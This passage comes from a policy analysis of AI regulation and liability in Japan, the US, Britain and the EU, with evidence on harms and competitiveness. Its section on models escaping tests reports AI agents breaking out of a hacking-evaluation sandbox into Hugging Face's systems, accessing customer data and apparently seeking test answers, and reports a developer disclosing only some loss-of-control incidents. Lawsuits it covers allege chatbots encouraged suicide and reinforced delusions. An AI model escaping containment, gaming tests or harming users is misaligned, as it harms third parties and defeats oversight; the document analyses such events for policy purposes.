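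METI thinks that developers of assistive AI will seldom owe compensation to third parties, because users are supposed to check what the software produces. It cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed his car's navigation system down a narrow road and trees scratched the car. The Fukushima District Court rejected his claim against the system's makers, partly because a driver is best placed to judge whether a road is safe.

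This reasoning works less well when users can't see the error. A bank employee, for example, may have no way to tell that transaction-screening software has flagged the wrong customer. METI accepts that users cannot always check such output easily. It suggests that users may have to gather information and take precautions in advance, and that courts may ask whether the developer should have designed the system differently.

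The voluntary guidelines can also affect liability. If a firm analysed its risks as the government recommends and an unusual danger still emerged, a court could count the analysis as evidence that the firm could not have foreseen it. Following the guidelines is not a complete defence, and ignoring them does not prove carelessness. This arrangement is a weak version of Schwartzstein and Shleifer's proposal that compliance should reduce liability.

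METI said in its announcement that firms hesitated to develop or adopt AI because too few court decisions showed who would pay for an accident. This reason for issuing the guidance would apply even without foreign rivals. METI tried to make the existing law more predictable without reducing what victims can claim. The guidance does not bind judges, so they can still disagree.

### California's veto and its second attempt

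The first big American dispute was between California's legislature and its governor. In 2024 legislators passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose violations caused serious harm.

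OpenAI made the competitiveness argument, warning that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta, Google and several members of Congress also opposed it. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk supported it. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied to OpenAI that it would cover any company doing business in California, so leaving the state would not help.

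Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill judged models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. A small model in a power station might be more dangerous than a large one that writes emails. That objection was not about competitiveness, although concern for the state's industry made the veto easier.

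A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 left out SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements, so opponents of the earlier bill won much of what they wanted, but they did not prevent regulation.

### Washington tries to stop the states

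On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by his predecessor, Joe Biden, that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. It was the closest thing to a federal safety rule. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan in which it called winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In February 2026, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in India that the vice president had sought to move the debate "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

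Republicans in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China win the race. State attorneys general, child-safety groups and many Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed it because he thought ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

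The competitiveness argument for the US moratorium on state AI rules was weak for two reasons. First, China also regulates AI, and since August 2023 has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Second, complying with 50 different state laws would be expensive, but a single federal standard would solve that problem. The moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them, unlike the bill on automated trucks that both parties later supported in a House committee.

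Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states that had "onerous" ones with the loss of some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and other states went ahead. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act the following week, after negotiating the maximum fine for a first violation down from $10 million to $1 million. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

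Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits were among the parts of SB 1047 that California had given up.

### Shields from lawsuits, and the opposite

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act, which would protect an AI developer from certain lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the model's specifications and known limits. Lummis mainly promised predictable standards rather than arguing that rivals are ahead.

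The shield would leave the professional as the main person to sue. That makes sense if a doctor can spot the software's mistakes, but it makes much less sense if an error looks like a sound diagnosis. The history of American liability shields also offers only limited support for the proposal. An AI developer can improve its own model, so it resembles a medical device maker more than a distant supplier such as DuPont.

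Other legislators want to make suing easier. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also drafted a bill to help injured people sue developers. Congress has not passed the shield or either of these bills. California, however, has barred companies since January 2026 from defending themselves in court by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

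### The turn of 2026

Attitudes in Washington changed as AI became more capable and safety failures accumulated. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a wakeup call" and argued that no company should decide alone whether to release such systems. It wanted government experts to test the most powerful ones before release, as regulators do for aircraft and medicines.

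In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he had concerns about the policy, but he signed a similar one less than two weeks later, on 2 June (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the government did not publish. In a September letter released by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to make the framework public. The signatories included supporters of American innovation, so the dispute was no longer simply between safety advocates and industry.

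On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

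The accord sets stricter expectations for companies than federal policy did a year earlier. But the firms with the most to lose from strict audits will choose their own auditors, and companies can withdraw without legal penalty. The accord leaves room for future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented the accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it "a start".

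Amodei has since called for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which would require risk assessments and outside tests and let the government block risky training. A company may want such a law because it would also bind its competitors, so being careful would no longer mean falling behind. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big firms want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. That is a fair suspicion of any company that asks for regulation, but it applies less to the main duties in California's and New York's laws, which cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

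Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

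| Measure | Purpose | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Safety plans, audits and state lawsuits | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| Ten-year moratorium | Stop states enforcing AI laws | The Senate removed it in 2025 |
| RISE Act | Shield developers from some lawsuits | Not law |
| AI LEAD Act | Apply product liability to AI | Not law |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | Law, in force since January 2026 |
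| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster reports | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Create a federal regulator | Not law |

### Britain's missing bill

The competitiveness argument was already strong in Britain before the current government took office. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee concluded in early 2024 that the government of the day had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety and would fall behind competitors unless it did more to promote opportunities. The committee also warned that a few large firms might capture their regulators, so it was not simply speaking for industry.

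Labour won the election that July and promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers then repeatedly put off the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they were delaying it partly to align with the Trump administration, and that they worried it could make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The delay is a relaxation, although the government never published a bill.

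That same month the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models. Ministers told it to concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to drop work on bias and freedom of speech. Many people took the announcement as a concession to Washington because it came three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris. The change did not affect companies' legal duties, because the institute had never had the power to impose any.

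The British government has argued more openly for regulatory sandboxes. In October 2025 it proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which firms could test products in areas such as healthcare and transport while regulators temporarily relaxed particular rules. Its main reason was economic growth. A sandbox is easier to defend than a general exemption, because regulators can watch a limited number of users and end the trial if something goes wrong. But with so few users, regulators learn little about rare harms, just as a small fleet of driverless cars reveals little about how often such cars cause deaths.

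By autumn 2026 the British government was under pressure to act but could not agree on how far rules should go, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but argued that no country could deal with the problem alone (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He announced defences against AI threats, including changes to existing laws and better incident response (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

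Two parliamentary committees wanted much more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British protection, including inadequate liability and the lack of compulsory incident reporting or any power to stop a release (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). AISI has access to models before release only because companies allow it.

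The business committee also used economic growth to argue for regulation. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but argued that firms and the public would not adopt technology they did not trust. Ministers had made a similar point about liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* reported early findings from a government review, which suggested that unclear responsibility was slowing adoption because businesses could be "on the hook" for risks they did not understand.

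### The fear of losing American models

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to regulate or slow frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and he opposed legally requiring independent tests before release (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). This is an unusual version of the competitiveness argument, because Reynolds worried mainly that British businesses would have to work without the best foreign tools, rather than that British developers would fall behind foreign ones.

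The risk is real but hard to estimate. In 2024 Meta withheld an AI model that could handle images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. However, American developers still sell their main models in California, whose economy is slightly larger than Britain's, and in the EU, where the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These examples suggest that companies will tolerate publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a compulsory test before each release, which could delay a launch by weeks.

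The Guardian reported, and Constantin repeats, that officials also feared creating a regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. But access that depends on a company's goodwill is least reliable when the institute finds something the company doesn't want to hear, which is why the business committee wanted a statutory power to inspect models.

Reynolds faced opposition. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become the norm. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argued that Parliament could set terms for AI sold in Britain even if it could not control what other countries built. Such a law could govern sales, but it would do little about models that anyone can download from abroad. For now Reynolds's view has prevailed, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority of Britain's G20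 presidency in 2027 (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

### Britain's review of product liability

Britain may tighten liability before it writes a safety rule. Its product liability law dates from 1987, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers downloaded software. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, has provisionally proposed counting software and AI systems as products, however a company supplies them (Law Commission's *Product liability*).

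The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) raise two further problems. Courts judge whether a product was defective when the maker supplied it, so a victim may have no claim if a fault emerges later. The current definition of damage may also leave out lost or corrupted data. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the review must balance protection for injured people against support for innovation and growth, which gives companies an opening to make the competitiveness argument. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

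A separate group of legal experts, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, has been drafting a statement on how English law already deals with harm from AI. The taskforce thinks truly new legal problems are rare and courts can resolve many cases with established principles, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). Like METI's guidance in Japan, the statement could reduce firms' uncertainty without reducing their responsibility. It would not help victims who cannot obtain the evidence they need. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists the difficulty of identifying the cause of a harm among the main weaknesses of existing law.

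## Is there evidence that lighter AI rules have raised harm?

No study has yet shown that lighter AI rules cause more harm for the same amount of use. Lawsuits and companies' own reports describe serious harm involving AI, but they rarely connect it to a rule that a government relaxed.

### Why Japan and the EU are hard to compare

Japan's AI law has no penalties and the EU's has a long list of duties, but comparing the two is not yet a good test of whether lighter rules raise harm, because most of the EU's duties have not begun. Until December 2027, a company that sells hiring software in Munich has no more duty under AI law to test it for bias than one that sells it in Osaka. The EU rules for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but people in Japan use many of the same models, so a comparison could miss any benefit from those rules.

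Harm from AI can also cross borders. The San Francisco news site Mission Local cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) hijacked a German website in May 2026. A count of harms by country would place this one in the EU, although an American company's agents caused it.

Differences in reporting rules would also distort the comparison, because the EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents and Japan does not.

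### Lawsuits over chatbots

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide and violence. The suits rely on existing consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

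Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, accusing the company of concealing risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). There are also dozens of private suits. In an early one, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, blamed ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

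OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It also said it wanted policies that cover the whole industry.

The lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots make suicide more common. In October 2025, OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users and estimated that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal planning in their conversations each week. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 70,000 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect. Chatbots may also have saved some users by directing them to help, and those cases don't lead to lawsuits. A lawsuit can show, through the transcripts, how the product behaved with one person and whether the company could have prevented that behavior.

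These harms are hard to blame on a relaxation of the rules, because there were few safety rules for chatbots to relax. The federal reporting order that President Trump revoked in 2025 mainly covered dangers such as weapons and hacking. The closest missed opportunity was a California bill to keep companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots might foreseeably encourage self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. His stated reason, that it could lead to a complete ban for minors, was not about competitiveness. He signed a milder law requiring operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The vetoed bill could not have helped Raine, who died in April 2025.

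### Models that got out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

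California's SB 53 was already in force and required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. An official from that office told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why California's AI law may not have required OpenAI to report that its models escaped their sandbox. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's test was arguably not designed to provoke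 this behaviour, but that the condition about higher risk would be difficult to meet. In *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED interprets the law as excluding this kind of evaluation altogether.

Arnold and Llerena also point out that the fourth category is circular. A company has to report an incident only once it knows that the incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe, but officials need the report to find that out.

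This gap exists partly because legislators relaxed SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

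| Rule | What became of it | Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order to report safety tests | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Only in part, since it concerned test results and security measures |
| California's SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Possibly |
| SB 53 before its amendments | Legislators narrowed it in 2025 | Probably, if the wider wording applied to a loss of control |
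| SB 53 as passed | In force since January 2026 | No, according to the state |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 | No, since they cover systems sold for listed uses |

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. It might have, but its definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request only if this demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Lawyers could have argued over that condition too. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026, so an auditor might have examined OpenAI's safeguards before July.

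An earlier report might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though a report made after the break-in could not. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. If the company had been obliged to report it then, the state could have asked questions two months before the attack. The outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to investigate could not determine what the company knew, because they had agreed to examine only 18 days, starting on 26 June.

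### What California's suit brought out

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in, calling it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit uses the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It does not rely on the state's AI law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises deceived the public. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

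According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, about a third. Xinhua reports that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, so investigators could learn things that the incident-reporting law had not revealed.

The fines are small. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and an order to give up profits or change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more.

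People outside the government cannot easily tell whether companies obey SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without following its published safety commitments. OpenAI said it had complied. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

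### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly news stories, and its editors group those about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles. Stanford University's AI Index, using the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from 149 in 2023.

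The number of incidents in such a database depends on three things:

incidents recorded = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that reach the database

An invented example shows how far the count can differ from the harm rate.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of a chatbot | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that reaches the database | 1% | 2% |
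| Incidents recorded | 10 | 30 |

The chatbot's harm per use halved, but total harm rose by half because use tripled. The database lists three times as many incidents. The share of incidents that reaches the database could easily double after a scandal, because journalists look for more AI stories.

ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024, while recorded AI incidents rose by 56%. Incidents per weekly ChatGPT user therefore almost halved, but this is not a reliable measure of the harm rate, because many incidents involve other kinds of AI, such as fake videos and driverless cars, and nobody knows how much people used AI overall.

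Some harms almost never reach a database. A job applicant rejected by biased software usually doesn't know about the bias, so the case doesn't make the news. Counts by country are even less reliable, because English-language media and famous companies get more attention.

Databases are more useful for showing that a certain kind of failure exists and whether it recurs after a company has promised to fix it. A regulator could learn a lot from them about what to test for, but could not use them to determine whether Japan's approach is safer than the EU's.

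### Comparisons that might work

A good comparison needs a product that differs between places, and such differences occasionally arise. Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks in spring 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around the block rose. The study had a real comparison group and shows how quickly people can get around a national rule, but it measured lost work, not harm avoided.

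New York City has required employers since July 2023 to get a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. Researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published one. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. This discretion also makes the law nearly useless for research, because nobody can tell employers that changed their behaviour from those that ignored the rule or had no such tool.

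New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022, mainly because of violent crime. Politico found that officers made only 15 searches in most of the following year, nearly all for Black suspects, and that these led to one arrest. But the Washington Post reported in 2025 that police had also been receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network, and that these alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. A study based on the official searches would therefore have missed most of the public's exposure to the technology.

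The EU's delay could eventually let researchers compare older hiring tools with newer ones, because high-risk systems already on sale in December 2027 can stay exempt. But firms can launch early to stay exempt, which would weaken the comparison. Firms' duty to report serious incidents with these systems will in practice also be delayed, so there will be little data from before the rules apply.

Counts of American incident reports will be less informative than they seem. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, and Arnold and Llerena note that New York, Illinois and California define a critical safety incident identically. If the same company reports to both New York and California, differences in the counts would mostly reflect deadlines and paperwork. Reports to California are exempt from public records requests, and legislators may receive redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025).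 From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary without names. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the summary might list no incidents, which would be weak evidence that none occurred.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). These summaries are confidential too, so they could help officials but not outside researchers.

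### Is existing law coping?

On one reading of this record, courts and existing law are coping. States needed no AI law to sue OpenAI, and the same kind of claim has worked against other technology firms. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. If this reading is right, companies should change their products when victims sue, and the same harms should become rarer per user without new safety rules. Consistent with that, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, after Florida and many families had sued. However, bad publicity and the prospect of new laws may also have prompted the change.

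The other reading is that harm is arriving before the rules. If so, several companies will have similar failures, officials will usually learn of them from the press or the victims, and governments will write rules only afterwards. The summer of 2026 fits this well. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, but most of what the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in came from the two companies and from researchers whom OpenAI let in. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The November recommendations include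 independent testing, wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California (2026), *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). SB 1047 had contained audits and a shutdown requirement.

The first reading is more convincing for chatbots that harm their users, because these cases have an identifiable victim, a written record of the conversation and a company that can afford to pay. Lawsuits, such as those 42 attorneys general filed against Meta in 2023, are slow, but they give companies a reason to be careful.

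The second reading is stronger for models that escape from tests. Hugging Face had little reason to sue, because it lost little and worked with OpenAI on the investigation. Most of the other incidents may have had no obvious victim. A worse escape could cause more damage than any company could pay for. Shavell's analysis of liability supports safety rules in both situations, because the threat of a lawsuit does little when victims don't sue or the firm can't pay.

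## Do looser rules keep industry at home?

The competitiveness argument assumes that strict rules make domestic firms fall behind and that looser ones would help them catch up. Whether a rule can drive firms away depends partly on where it applies. Some rules apply where a firm works, so a company can avoid California's rules on testing driverless cars by testing them in Arizona. Product rules usually apply where a firm sells, so a robot maker that moves from Munich to Texas must still follow European rules for the robots it sells in Europe.

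### Undercutting and trading up

In 1933 US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that states competing to register companies were in a race "not of diligence but of laxity". The law professor William Cary called it a "race for the bottom" in 1974. Each state earns more fees if its company law is slightly laxer than its neighbours', so the neighbours relax theirs too. Every state ends up with laxer law than it wanted, and none gains an advantage. The same could happen with safety rules if governments compete for jobs.

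Laxer rules are not always worse, however. The legal scholar Peter Swire distinguishes whether competition makes rules laxer from whether the result is desirable. Judge Ralph Winter, for example, thought that competition between states improved company law.

*Trading up* (Vogel, 1995) describes the opposite pattern, the "California effect". When a large market such as California adopts strict limits on car emissions, manufacturers elsewhere redesign their cars to keep selling there. They then have a reason to support the same limits at home, where their rivals may not have paid for a redesign yet.

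The evidence for both theories is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export cars to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) found that California had at best a minor influence on other states' spending to reduce pollution between 1977 and 1994. Researchers have not found a general race to the bottom in environmental rules either. Vogel argues that this is because these rules usually cost firms too little to be worth competing over.

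Self-driving cars have followed both patterns. Uber moved its test cars to Arizona to avoid a California permit, and Arizona's governor welcomed the company. But when California barred Waymo from its freeways in 2026, Waymo stopped freeway trips in every state.

The business scholar Michael Porter made a bolder claim, that well-designed rules can make firms more competitive. A strict rule may push a firm to redesign a wasteful process, and if other countries later adopt similar rules, the firm already has a product to sell there. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, report some support for the weaker version of this claim, that rules prompt innovation. Researchers still disagree about whether the innovation also covers the cost of compliance, and most of the research concerns pollution.

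*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, concludes that rules work best when they set ambitious goals and let firms choose how to meet them. Britain's requirement that a driverless car be as safe as a careful and competent human driver fits that description, unlike a rule that every car must have a brake pedal.

### What the EU's privacy law did to firms

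The best evidence on strict digital rules comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires firms to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. It covers any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever the firm is based. Studies of the GDPR can show whether a strict rule hindered firms, but not that loosening it would bring them back.

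Investment in EU start-ups fell relative to other countries after the GDPR took effect. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a difference-in-differences study by Jia, Jin and Wagman of deals from January 2014 to April 2019. The EU had 26.1% fewer venture deals a month than if it had kept pace with the United States. The fall was about 31% for start-ups that rely heavily on data.

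This method can overstate the damage if investors move money from one group to the other. Suppose the EU and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and investors then move ten deals from the EU to the United States. EU deals have fallen by 10%, but they are now 18% below the US number.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) later found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors pulled back most. The number of EU deals they led fell by 20.6%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, which could be due to chance. The two groups also invested together more often, which suggests that Americans wanted partners who understood the local rules.

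The revised version, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues, also compares industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% relative to the less data-heavy ones. This is stronger evidence that the GDPR was responsible, because a general slowdown in Europe would have affected both kinds of industry.

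The evidence on apps is weaker. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%. The study had no comparison group, since almost any app could have European users.

Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google began a large purge of outdated apps in 2018. Apple's store, which the GDPR also covered, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, much as it had before. Google's purge therefore probably explains most of the disappearances. But one in seven of the German developers whom Janßen and colleagues surveyed had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, so the GDPR did have some effect.

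The GDPR also favoured large suppliers at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week of the law taking effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. According to the blog Silicon Continent, Google and Facebook gained the most, and the effect lessened over time. A rule that applies to everyone can therefore favour foreign firms if they are the large ones.

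*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a cloud-computing company to measure the effect of the GDPR. After the law took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American firms, as if data had become 22% more expensive. Because data is a minor expense for most firms, total production costs rose by only 0.1–0.6%. Few companies would relocate over so small an increase. By contrast, DuPont stopped supplying implant makers because its legal costs far exceeded its sales to them.

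### Is regulation the reason Europe trails?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that Europe's weakness in technology has other causes. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, blames four:

- different languages and national laws, which make it hard to grow across the EU;
- a shortage of capital for growing companies;
- bankruptcy laws that punish failure;
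- less success than the United States in attracting foreign talent.

She also argues that Europe's stricter technology rules cannot have caused its lag, because the lag began before them. As the legal scholar Tal Zarsky summarises the argument in a review for Jotwell, EU rules were not very different from American ones until about 2010, and by then Europe had already failed to produce a Google or an Amazon.

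Tomić and Dragičević compared 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much of the gap between EU and American spending on research and development is due to each factor.

| Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Fewer high-tech industries | 48% |
| Less public research spending | 34% |
| Less venture capital | 12% |
| Less integrated market | 8% |
| Stricter regulation | 2% |

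The shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The regulation index covers product markets in general, not privacy or AI rules. The method could also hide an effect of regulation. If strict rules discouraged people from starting data companies, Europe would have fewer high-tech industries, and the table would count the loss under that shortage rather than under regulation.

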